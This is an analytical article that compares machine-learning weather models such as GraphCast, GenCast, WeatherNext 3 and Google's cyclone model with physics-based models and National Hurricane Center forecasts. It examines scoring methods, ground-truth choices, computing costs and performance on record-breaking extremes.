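GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 targets. A target is one quantity at one height and one lead time, such as the temperature about five kilometres up, three days ahead. Lam and colleagues scored 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 lead times. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets (44 combinations at 30 lead times), according to the published figure in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026); the preprint had 97.4%.

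For each target, the researchers average the error over the whole globe and the whole test year. GraphCast's measure was the root-mean-square error,

RMSE = √[ average of (forecast − truth)² ]

and GenCast's was the CRPS, which scores the whole ensemble. The model with the lower number wins the target.

The percentages are less conclusive than they sound, because the targets overlap so much. A model that forecasts temperature well at five kilometres on day three will almost certainly do so at six kilometres on day three and a half. The percentages also depend on which targets are counted, even when the forecasts are the same. HRES did best in the stratosphere, and when Lam and colleagues left out the highest of their 13 levels, GraphCast's share of significant wins rose from 90% to 97%. Without the two highest levels, it was 99.7%. The weather at those two levels, roughly 16 and 20 kilometres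 up, matters little to most users, so the higher figures may be more relevant to them.

A target also counts as a win whether the margin is 1% or 30%. On the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, which forecasters traditionally use to compare models, GraphCast's error was 7% to 14% lower than HRES's. Price and colleagues found margins of 10% to 30% for GenCast on surface quantities and some others in the first few days. When they scored the average of each ensemble alone, using RMSE, GenCast was still significantly better on 82% of targets.

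A lower average error does not always mean a more useful forecast. Price and colleagues considered a health service deciding whether to prepare for a once-in-seven-years heatwave. If preparing costs one-twentieth as much as being caught unprepared, the service should prepare whenever the probability of the heatwave is above that ratio, 5%. One day ahead, GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as the physics-based ensemble's, on a scale where 0 is the value of knowing only the usual climate and 1 is that of a perfect forecast.

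But Messori and colleagues describe a similar study of ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, in which the choice between AIFS and HRES depended on the place, the quantity being forecast and the costs. HRES was worth more where protection was cheap, because it caught more of the extremes, and AIFS was worth more where protection was expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms. Messori and colleagues also reviewed 73 papers and found that learned models kept some advantage on the kinds of extremes already in their training data, though it was smaller than their advantage on average weather.

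### WeatherNext 3's scores

By 2026, new learned models were competing mainly with other learned models. Rasp and colleagues mainly compared WeatherNext 3 with WeatherNext 2, Google's previous model, which already used the Functional Generative Network design. On 2024 weather, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was about 5% lower for most upper-air quantities beyond the first few days, and lower for every surface quantity. WeatherNext 3 was sometimes worse at six hours ahead, but this hardly matters in practice because global forecasts take about seven hours to reach anyone.

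Rasp and colleagues tested their model at weather stations they had kept out of training. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature there was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The model did only a few per cent better at the stations it had trained on, so it had learned something general about local temperature rather than memorising the stations.

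The 40% figure comes from the station output, which was trained on thermometer readings, while the physics-based forecasts were corrected only for the height of the station. Weather services have used statistics to adjust their forecasts to local stations for decades, as Rasp and colleagues point out. A comparison with adjusted forecasts would probably show a smaller gap. WeatherNext 3's gridded forecast, which was not trained on station data, also did well at stations. For wind, which the station output does not cover, the gridded forecast's CRPS was about 5% lower than the other models' at short lead times.

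Information from the future can slip into tests on past weather, so Rasp and colleagues also scored the forecasts that WeatherNext 3 issued between 1 July and 11 August 2026, using a version trained on data up to 30 June. They compared it mainly with the ensemble version of AIFS. In the first week of the forecasts, WeatherNext 3's errors in the upper air were about 10% lower on average. Six weeks of one summer is a small sample, and Google was testing its own model, but the result agrees with the one for 2024.

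### How the ground truth changes the ranking

The ranking of two models can depend on which record researchers score them against. Suppose a reanalysis makes a mountain valley 2°C warmer than it is. A network trained on the reanalysis will forecast temperatures there 2°C too high. Measured against the reanalysis, the network has no error, while a physics-based model that gets the valley right is 2°C off. Scoring both against a thermometer in the valley would reverse the result.

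To avoid this unfair penalty, Lam and colleagues and Price and colleagues scored each model against its own analysis. The two models are then scored against slightly different records, and one record may be easier to predict, for example because it is smoother. Many other studies score every model against the same record, but Messori and colleagues warn that ERA5 can favour the learned models and the operational analysis can favour HRES.

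Weather stations provide a more independent check, and learned models can lose their lead when tested against station measurements. Messori and colleagues cite a study of surface winds in California in which learned models were about as good as two global physics-based models and clearly worse than a regional physics-based model with a finer grid. For the strength of tropical cyclones, which model does best can depend on whether forecasts are compared with ERA5 or with the record that analysts finalize after the storm.

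The measured improvement in WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts depends heavily on the data used to check them. At short lead times, its CRPS was lower than that of WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble by up to 60% against a satellite product, up to 30% against ground radar in the United States, and up to 10% against rain gauges. All three comparisons used the same output of the model. The biggest improvement was against the satellite product, IMERG, but another of the model's outputs was trained on IMERG, so Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an independent test.

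In the live test, the ground truths for WeatherNext 3 and AIFS came from the same ECMWF data, but ECMWF had first converted one of them to an intermediate grid. Rasp and colleagues found that this conversion alone meaningfully affected the scores. It explains part of WeatherNext 3's lead at the surface, though WeatherNext 3 still led on most quantities after they allowed for it.

Checking forecasts only against weather stations would leave gaps, because stations measure only surface conditions and most are in rich countries. Rasp and colleagues picked the held-back stations at random, so these presumably cluster in the same regions as the ones used for training, and good scores at them are weak evidence of accuracy in places with few stations, such as the Andes. A thermometer also measures one spot, while a forecast gives the average for a grid square many kilometres wide. The safest evidence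 that a model is better than others is that it scores higher against several records with different faults, as WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts did.

### Can a five-day forecast match a one-day forecast?

In 2026 the news outlet Semafor reported that five-day forecasts from WindBorne, a company that flies weather balloons and sells forecasts, were as accurate as one-day forecasts from leading physics-based models. If this were true of weather in general, it would be a gain of four days of lead time. ECMWF and similar forecasting centers have historically gained about one day per decade.

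WindBorne's own claim is narrower. *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* (2026) puts the match at 4.5 days, and only for the temperature two metres above the ground. The comparison covers July 2025 to March 2026 and uses the RMSE of each ensemble's average. WindBorne says its model was also more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based and learned ensembles on everything else it checked, but doesn't claim a lead of several days for wind or rain.

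WindBorne's public scoreboard, *WeatherMesh Benchmarks*, probably puts ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at a disadvantage, because it uses ERA5 as the ground truth for every model and those forecasts already differ from ERA5 when they start. This initial error matters most at one day ahead, when the real forecast error is still small. WindBorne says its checks against weather stations and its own balloons agree with the ERA5 results, but the scoreboard shows no figures for these checks.

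Expressing the advantage in days also makes it look bigger. Suppose that a physics-based model's temperature error is 1°C at one day ahead and grows by 0.1°C with each further day, and that a rival's error is always 26% lower. The rival reaches 1°C when

0.74 × [1 + 0.1 × (t − 1)] = 1

which gives t = 4.5 days. If the error grew by 0.5°C a day instead, the same 26% advantage would be worth only 0.7 of a day. These numbers are invented, but a 26% advantage is well within the range of WindBorne's results, which go up to 38%. Surface temperature is a quantity for which the error can start high and grow slowly, because a coarse model gets hills and coastlines wrong from the first hour.

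WindBorne averaged 128 forecasts and ECMWF only 51, which should give WindBorne a small advantage in the comparison because averaging more forecasts reduces the error. In a well-calibrated ensemble of M members, the squared error of the average is proportional to 1 + 1/M, so the larger ensemble would lower the RMSE by about 0.6%.

The result behind "five-day forecasts as good as one-day forecasts" covers only surface temperature, not the weather in general. WindBorne's model may well be excellent at surface temperature, and WeatherNext 3's results at held-out stations make a large improvement over raw physics-based forecasts quite plausible.

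### Whether the gains are slowing

In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) remark that scores are starting to improve more slowly after the initial surge. They say this in passing and without figures, in an article about how weather centres should change the way they work. Peter Dueben works at ECMWF and his co-authors work elsewhere, and they stress that the views are their own.

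Rasp and colleagues, writing three months later, say progress has accelerated. WeatherNext 3's 5% improvement over its predecessor took slightly over a year, and they equate it with about six hours of extra lead time. That is about twice the historical rate of a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. The two statements are compatible because the jump from physics-based models to the first learned ones was much larger than 5% on many quantities, so the steps since then could be smaller and still be faster than the historical rate.

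### Computing time and its hidden costs

| Model | Length of forecast | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 10 days | about an hour | supercomputer |
| GraphCast | 10 days | under a minute | 1 TPU v4 |
| GenCast, one ensemble member | 15 days | about 8 minutes | 1 TPU v5 |
| WeatherNext 3, one ensemble member | 15 days | about 6.3 minutes | 4 TPU v5p |

GraphCast runs on a single TPU, a chip that Google designs for neural networks, while HRES needs a supercomputer. GraphCast finishes at least sixty times faster, and the difference in total computing is much larger because it uses only one chip. HRES produces forecasts on a finer grid, though, with about six times as many points at each level.

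The speed advantage has also shrunk as developers have built learned models to do more. A GenCast ensemble consists of 50 forecasts, which take eight minutes on 50 chips but would take nearly seven hours on one. A full WeatherNext 3 ensemble has 64 members, which together take about 27 hours of chip time. If Google runs all 64 every hour, it needs about 27 chips running continuously.

Training takes additional chip time. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or two and a half years of work for one chip. Rasp and colleagues report that training the two networks in WeatherNext 3 took 4.8 chip-years on one type of TPU and 8.9 on a newer type. At the hourly rate above, running the model would use that much chip time in roughly six months, although the chips differ. Training therefore takes substantial computing time, but for a model in constant use, running it takes more.

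The largest omission from the times above is the work of producing ERA5. A weather service choosing what to run tomorrow can ignore that work, since ECMWF has already done it and anyone can reuse the data. But it has to be counted when judging a claim that machine learning makes simulation unnecessary. Some of this work also continues, because most learned models need a new analysis for each forecast. Dueben and colleagues call the computing needed to produce a learned forecast negligible with "training efforts aside", and add that current systems still largely depend on traditional models for their starting states and training data.

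Vendors' figures are harder to interpret. WindBorne advertises forecasts that are "up to 100,000x faster" than physics-based ones. The figure presumably reflects the hardware used as well as the running time. Running time alone cannot explain it, because a five-hour run would then take less than a fifth of a second, and WindBorne says its forecasts take seconds.

Speed is most valuable when it makes forecasts more up to date, which was already the best argument for the 2020 rainfall model. Rasp and colleagues tested this by comparing hourly WeatherNext 3 forecasts with forecasts from the same model run only every six hours. For near-term rain, the hourly forecasts gained two to three hours of lead time. Part of this gain comes from the model needing little computing, and part from satellite images that arrive every hour.

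### Resolution

The claim of "greater spatial resolution" held for the rainfall model but not for the global models that followed it. When GraphCast appeared with a grid of 0.25 degrees (about 28 kilometres at the equator), HRES already had a grid of 0.1 degrees (about 11 kilometres). ECMWF's physics-based ensemble moved from 0.2 to 0.1 degrees in mid-2023. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 stayed at 0.25 degrees.

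The labels were one reason that learned models had coarser resolution than physics-based ones. GraphCast and GenCast learned from ERA5 on a 0.25-degree grid, and a network cannot easily learn detail that is missing from its labels. WeatherNext 3 reached 0.1 degrees for surface quantities in 2026 by taking the labels for them from ECMWF's operational data instead, which meant giving up all data from before 2016. Many of the hourly labels are physics-based forecasts made one to five hours earlier, so WeatherNext 3 caught up with the resolution of physics-based models largely by learning from them.

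Its upper-air forecasts are still at 0.25 degrees, and most come only every six hours. The network still does its main computation on a mesh as coarse as GraphCast's, which leaves honeycomb patterns in individual forecasts, most severely in the rainfall and station outputs. The station temperatures can also jump at the boundary between six-hour steps. Most of these faults disappear in statistics such as the ensemble's median, and many users need only such statistics.

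WeatherNext 3's finer grid accounts for some of its lead over its predecessor in surface forecasts. When Rasp and colleagues compared the two models only at points half a degree apart, which both forecast directly, WeatherNext 3 still scored better, but by a smaller margin. The rest of its lead therefore comes from better forecasting.

Over smaller areas, grids can be much finer. WindBorne has a model with 3-kilometre spacing, the same as HRRR, and says it predicts temperature and wind at US weather stations more accurately than HRRR at every forecast hour. In 2020, Google's rainfall network was less accurate than HRRR from about the fifth hour. The two results are only loosely comparable, because one covers temperature and wind and the other rainfall, and because WindBorne's model is trained on station readings and HRRR is not.

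### Input data

The claim about "significantly less input data" is now the least accurate of the claims. It was fair for the rainfall network, which needed only an hour of maps, while NOAA collected about 100 terabytes of remote-sensing data a day for its forecasting systems.

GraphCast's input is only two weather states, but each is an analysis that condenses millions of readings. A physics-based forecast also starts from an analysis, so GraphCast does not reduce the need for observations. WeatherNext 3 adds twelve hourly satellite images to its two analyses because the extra information makes it more accurate.

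Learned models need far more data than physics-based models. A physics-based model can forecast from its equations and one starting state, while GraphCast needed 39 years of past weather before it could forecast. Lam and colleagues regard this need as an advantage because weather services have huge archives, and adding more past weather does not make a physics-based model more accurate. Experts have to improve its equations and methods by hand.

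## Live hurricane forecasts scored against human forecasters

A test on past weather can mislead if the model trained on data from the test period, or if its developers adjusted it until it did well there. A forecast issued before the event avoids both problems. Developers could still report only the storms they forecast best, so a fair test has to score every forecast from a whole season.

Hurricanes provide the best evidence of this kind. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its own forecasts and those of the main computer models after every season. In June 2025 Google began publishing forecasts from a machine learning model, and the NHC included them in its comparison. *weathernext cyclones*, the Hugging Face page for a community copy of the model, lists the version that ran that season as trained on data through 2024, so it could not have learned from the storms it forecast.

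### How the NHC scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predict the position of its centre and its maximum wind speed at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, the NHC compares these predictions with the best track, which is analysts' final estimate of the storm's position and strength. The track error is the distance between the predicted and recorded centres, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). The intensity error is the difference between the predicted and recorded maximum wind speeds, in knots (nautical miles per hour). *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and gives the results for 2025.

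Some storms are much easier to forecast than others, so the NHC also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For tracks, the baseline is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but not the state of the atmosphere. For Atlantic storms in 2025, CLIPER5's two-day forecasts were off by 190.6 nautical miles on average and the official forecasts by 53.4, a skill of 72%. The baseline matters even more for intensity. Official intensity errors in the Atlantic were up to 50% larger in 2025 than in the previous five years, but the baseline's errors grew by up to 90%. The storms were unusually hard to forecast, and the forecasters' skill stayed near its record level.

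The NHC compares models on the same set of forecasts, because a model with no forecasts for the hardest storms would otherwise look better than it was. Google's forecasts were unavailable early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

Unlike Google's 2019 test of its rainfall network, the comparison scores only forecasts that would have arrived in time to use. The NHC publishes its forecast three hours after the nominal starting time, before most physics-based models have finished running. The NHC therefore takes a model's previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength.

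### Google's cyclone model

Google described the model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in the *Nature* paper *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's summary, *WeatherNext* (2026), it is a Functional Generative Network that predicts the global weather together with each cyclone's track, strength and how far its winds extend. It trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on IBTrACS, an international archive with best tracks for nearly 5,000 storms. It produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026.

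Forecasters have usually needed different models for track and intensity. Large air currents steer a storm, and a coarse global model can represent them. The storm's intensity depends on conditions around its core, which seemed to require a much finer grid. WeatherNext Cyclones has grid points 28 kilometres apart, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open question how the model predicts intensity so accurately at that resolution. The labels are probably part of the answer, because the network does not have to reproduce the core in detail if it can learn what wind speeds analysts recorded for past storms in similar surroundings.

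Before the first live season, Google tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. FOX Weather's *Google releases AI-based weather model aimed at improving hurricane forecasts* reported that the model's five-day tracks were on average more than 85 miles closer to the true position than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Google DeepMind later claimed, summarizing the tests, that the model gave about one extra day of lead time, with three-day forecasts as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

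### Results for 2025

The NHC issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025. Its average track error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead to 162 at 120 hours ahead. The table gives the errors of the NHC and of Google's ensemble average on the forecasts that could be compared.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
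|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's forecasts as slightly better than the official ones in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. This somewhat understates the difference, because DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% lower from 24 to 72 hours. At five days, the official Atlantic forecast was a little better. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equally accurate for the first day and a half, after which DeepMind was more accurate, with an error 27% lower at four days. The official eastern Pacific forecasts it beat were the most accurate the NHC had ever issued at those lead times.

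The samples are small, especially at long lead times. The five-day comparison covers only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. DeepMind did best at different lead times in the two oceans, which suggests that the exact pattern is partly due to chance.

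Google's claim of an extra day was roughly right. DeepMind's average error in the Atlantic was 66.5 nautical miles at three days, close to the 65.2 of ECMWF's physics-based model at two days. The gain over human forecasters was smaller, at about nine hours. At five days, DeepMind's error was smaller than the ECMWF model's by only about one nautical mile in the Atlantic and 49 (56 ordinary miles) in the eastern Pacific. Both differences are well below the 85 miles from the test on past storms, but that test used ECMWF's ensemble, while the NHC's comparison uses ECMWF's single forecast.

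The results for intensity were closer. In the Atlantic, DeepMind and the official forecast were within 1.5 knots of each other at every lead time, and DeepMind was more accurate only at 36, 48 and 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time.

These official forecasts do not show how well people can forecast without learned models. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, says that the centre began using AI models in late June 2025. DeepMind's model was therefore scored against experts who could often consult its forecasts before making their own.

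Forecasters did better with Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, than they would have by copying the models. Reinhart reports in the slides *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that DeepMind had the best track forecasts, comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. For intensity, the National Hurricane Center had lower errors than every model up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa had winds of only 40 knots, forecasters predicted that it would reach 125 knots. Google DeepMind says its model helped them make this forecast, which may well be true.

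### Claims in the press

Some news reports declared a winner before the NHC had finished scoring the forecasts. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, quoted early figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. In those figures, DeepMind's five-day forecasts had an average error of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the GFS, the main American physics-based model. The NHC's figures are almost the same, at 173 and 362. But the GFS was easier to beat than usual that year. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls it the model's worst season in over two decades.

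Jacobs also reported that DeepMind had beaten the official forecast and the consensus models, which combine the output of several other models. In the final Atlantic figures, this is true up to four days ahead, but at five days the official forecast and HCCA, the NHC's best consensus model, were more accurate. DeepMind beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at only three of the eight lead times, although Local 10 said it had done so at most of them.

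The NHC has also overstated its own results. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. He may have had several seasons in mind, but in 2025 DeepMind's model had a lower track error than the official forecast at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific.

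Hogsett, Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote Google's *Nature* paper, so the people who scored the 2025 season were not independent of the model's developers. This is less worrying than it would be in a test on past data, because the forecasts were already on record and the scoring rules were much older than the model.

### The 2026 season and the Albany study

DeepMind's lead in track forecasting seems to have grown in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of the *Nature* paper. The figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and HCCA's were better than both.

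These figures leave out the later part of the season. The NHC published its verification of 2025 on 30 March 2026, so a full count for 2026 is unlikely before spring 2027. News reports have so far concentrated on Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The forecast was impressive and made live, but a single storm chosen afterwards is still weak evidence. Hogsett warns against judging a model by one success or failure.

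The most independent check comes from Brian Tang and his team at the University at Albany. Their study, *Analysis of the Google WeatherNext Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasts*, began as a graduate class project and was published in *Geophysical Research Letters*. It covered 385 cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The model's forecasts were better than those of the US government's hurricane model from one to five days ahead, and about as good as those of professional forecasters beyond the first day. The "official" forecast that the model surpassed in the report's headline is that of the government's computer model, not that of the NHC's forecasters.

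*AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article on the study, describes more of the model's weaknesses. The model tended to predict winds that were too weak, and this error grew with lead time. It also underestimated how much rapidly strengthening storms would intensify. The actual wind speed fell outside the model's predicted range more often than it should have. An emergency planner could therefore get forecasts that are good on average and still be unprepared for the worst storms.

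Google's model began issuing public forecasts only in June 2025, so the forecasts for most of the study's four years were presumably produced after the storms. The team also used an older version of the model, and newer versions may have different faults.

### Why learned models make storms too weak

Weak winds are a much bigger problem in ECMWF's learned model, AIFS. In 2025 it forecast tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model and, according to Local 10, better even than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific. But its intensity forecasts had essentially no skill, meaning they were no more accurate than forecasts based only on how past storms behaved.

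Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AIFS's winds were almost 29 knots too low on average. They attribute this to its grid, which is too coarse for the core of a storm, and to its training on squared error, which blurs storms and so weakens their winds. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* supports the explanation about training. A model trained on several successive forecast steps, like the operational AIFS, forecast tracks well but made winds far too weak. A version without the multi-step training kept most of the track accuracy, and its intensity forecasts beyond 36 hours were better than the physics-based model's.

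In August 2026 ECMWF announced a second, smaller system that corrects AIFS's intensity forecasts without changing AIFS itself. It uses the predicted storm and the air around it to estimate the likely error in each forecast, then adjusts the forecast. The developers trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025. On average, the forecasts were 29 knots too low before correction and 2 knots too low after. For storms that strengthened rapidly, by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, the typical error fell from about 70 knots to 23. Overall, the corrected forecasts were about as accurate as those from Google's model.

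This test also used past storms, and ECMWF had not yet put the correction into real-time use. The correction worked only with the single AIFS forecast, not with the AIFS ensemble, which forecasters rely on more. Lowry therefore advised readers to remain wary when the ensemble forecasts weak storms for the rest of the 2026 season.

### Accuracy and consistency

Computer models can move a storm's predicted track back and forth from one run to the next. In an AFP report published in The Straits Times, Brown said individual models can "wildly flip" between forecast cycles. Human forecasters prefer to change their forecasts gradually, because people use each one to decide whether to evacuate a town.

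Lowry says that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy by changing its forecasts gradually. For example, if a new model run moves the expected landfall 100 miles east, a forecaster might move the official track 50 miles and wait for the next run. The official forecast will have been off by 50 miles for six hours if the shift was real, but the towns to the east will have avoided a false alarm if the next run moves the landfall back west.

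He gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's forecasts had much lower track errors for Lowell than any competitor's, including the NHC's, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones.

Average track error doesn't measure consistency, so it understates how useful the official forecast is to an emergency manager. Some of DeepMind's lead may come from official forecasters giving up accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Cangialosi and colleagues compared consistency for 2023 to 2025 and found that the official Atlantic forecasts changed less between cycles than those of HCCA and three physics-based models. They did not include DeepMind, which had been running for only one season.

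### The best track is a human label

The best track, the record used to score all these forecasts, is partly a matter of judgement. Cangialosi and colleagues call it a "subjectively smoothed representation" of the storm's history. A hurricane's eye wobbles as it travels, and a record with one position every six hours cannot show the wobbles properly, so analysts remove them. Even when they know exactly where the eye was at noon, the best track may put it five or ten miles away.

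The smoothing matters mainly for short forecasts. At 12 hours, DeepMind's lead over the official Atlantic forecast was less than one nautical mile, well below the amount of smoothing. At three days, its lead was 15 miles across more than a hundred forecasts, so smoothing is unlikely to explain it.

A storm's true wind speed is harder to establish than its position. Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026) built *TCBench*, a public test that scores cyclone forecasts against the IBTrACS archive. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks and note that weather agencies define storm intensity differently. They use the American definition, the highest wind sustained for one minute, and divide the winds from learned models by 0.88 to correct for bias. For a predicted wind of 100 knots, the correction adds almost 14 knots, nearly as much as the average wind speed error of official three-day Atlantic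 forecasts in 2025.

Analysts also influence which forecasts count. The NHC scores a forecast only if the best track classifies the system as a tropical cyclone both when the forecast starts and at the time it predicts, so it leaves out forecasts for times when analysts decide the storm had already died.

WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on best tracks, so it may have learned some of the analysts' habits as well as how storms behave. A model that learned to predict smooth tracks would score slightly better against a smoothed record. The official forecasters might benefit in the same way, since they work for the agency that produces the record.

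Hurricanes therefore only partly fit the 2020 claim by Schaekermann and Homan that human judgement is "insufficient or irrelevant" for such tasks. No person could have supplied accurate five-day forecasts as labels, but people did have to decide where thousands of past storms had been and how strong they were, which is much easier once the satellite images and aircraft readings are in. These labels seem to have helped, since AIFS learned without them and had no skill on intensity, while DeepMind's model learned from them and was about as good as the NHC. However, the two models differ in other ways too, and ECMWF's training experiment shows that labels do not fully explain the difference.

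### How forecasters use the models

The NHC treats learned models as additional guidance. Hogsett says that in 2024 and 2025 the centre was mainly testing them and learning when to trust them. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus models. HCCA, for example, weights its members by past performance and tries to correct their known biases.

Hogsett also argues that learned and physics-based models are complementary because they make different kinds of errors. If two forecasts have typical errors a and b, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is

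½ √(a² + b²)

If two forecasts have unrelated errors of 60 and 80 miles, their average is typically off by 50 miles, so even the worse model helps. But once the worse forecast's error is more than about 1.7 times the better one's, the average is worse than the better forecast alone. For forecasts two days ahead in the Atlantic in 2025, the error of ECMWF's physics-based model was about 1.6 times that of DeepMind's model, and the error of the GFS was 1.9 times as large as DeepMind's. By this rough calculation, averaging DeepMind's forecast with ECMWF's would still have improved it slightly, but averaging it with the GFS's would have made it worse. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the models start from many of the same observations and their errors are partly related. As learned models improve, forecasters will have to be more selective about what they blend with them.

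Tang points out that forecasters who know a model tends to make storms too weak can allow for this and check its output against observations and other models.

Large ensembles may change how the NHC calculates the risk of dangerous winds at a given place. It currently uses a statistical method that simulates 1,000 versions of a storm. Learned models can produce that many forecasts with little computing, and Local 10 reports that Google and NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, are experimenting with them for this purpose. The Albany result is a reason for caution, because 1,000 forecasts that are too similar would still understate the risk.

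Forecasters also have to decide how far to trust a forecast they cannot explain. In KJZZ's report, McNoldy says relying on these models "makes us a little uncomfortable", because forecasters like to know why an answer is right. Hogsett says researchers are working on ways to show why a model produced a particular forecast, but he expects a fuller answer to take a few years and many more storms.

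## Tests on weather outside the training record

Machine-learning hurricane models tended to underestimate the strongest storms, which are also the rarest in the training data. An out-of-sample event lies outside the range of that data. There is no obvious reason why a network trained only on past weather should forecast such an event well. None of its training examples determines what it should output at 45°C in a place where the record is 41°C.

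A physics-based model's equations apply equally above and below the local record, but it has other limits. Its grid squares are usually too large to resolve a single thunderstorm, so its developers represent convection, the rising of warm, moist air, with approximate formulas. Messori and colleagues point out that such formulas can work well in most conditions but less well in extreme ones. They add that the warming climate is breaking records much more often than a stable one would, so forecasters will face this problem more often.

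### Removing events from the training data

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by leaving some events out of the training data. Messori and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, which Scher and Messori published in 2019. It used Lorenz-63, a toy model of convection that consists of three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The state (x, y, z) never repeats exactly, but it keeps circling through a butterfly-shaped region called the attractor. A neural network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of the attractor from the training data, the network did very badly on that part. The same three equations hold everywhere on the attractor, so the network had evidently fitted the examples without learning the rule behind them.

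In 2025 Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet, a learned model of the global weather, on data that left out strong tropical cyclones. The model then did poorly at predicting storms of Category 5, the highest class.

*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) moved the storm that hit California's Oroville Dam in 2017 into other climates, and used a physics-based simulation as the ground truth for how the storm should change. In the test with a future climate, two learned models lost nearly all of the climate's effect within 24 hours.

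Weather that is unprecedented in one region may resemble events elsewhere in the training data. The rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 was roughly twice the region's maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The study that Messori and colleagues cite attributes this to similar events in other regions in the training data. This is plausible for GraphCast, which applies the same functions at every point on Earth. FourCastNet, by contrast, had no strong cyclones from any region to learn from. Dubai is only one event, though, and it was chosen after the forecasts had turned out well.

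A newer experiment is more encouraging, though it did not test a forecasting model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates rainfall maps of whole storms. Its developers removed from the training data all 96 storm periods whose combination of length and intensity passed a cut-off for the most extreme, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the first rainfall from each removed storm, and many of the 32 versions it generated for each also passed the cut-off. This shows that a learned model can produce storms beyond its training range, but StormGen did not have to recognise that an extreme storm was coming, because the developers told it that each storm was of an extreme type.

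### Record-breaking weather in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest peer-reviewed test of real forecasts, reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land square on a 0.25-degree grid in each calendar month, and counted any later value beyond these as a record. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

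These numbers count each grid square separately at each time, so a heatwave that covers 500 squares at noon on three days adds 1,500 records. The number of separate weather events is therefore far smaller. Even so, heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked.

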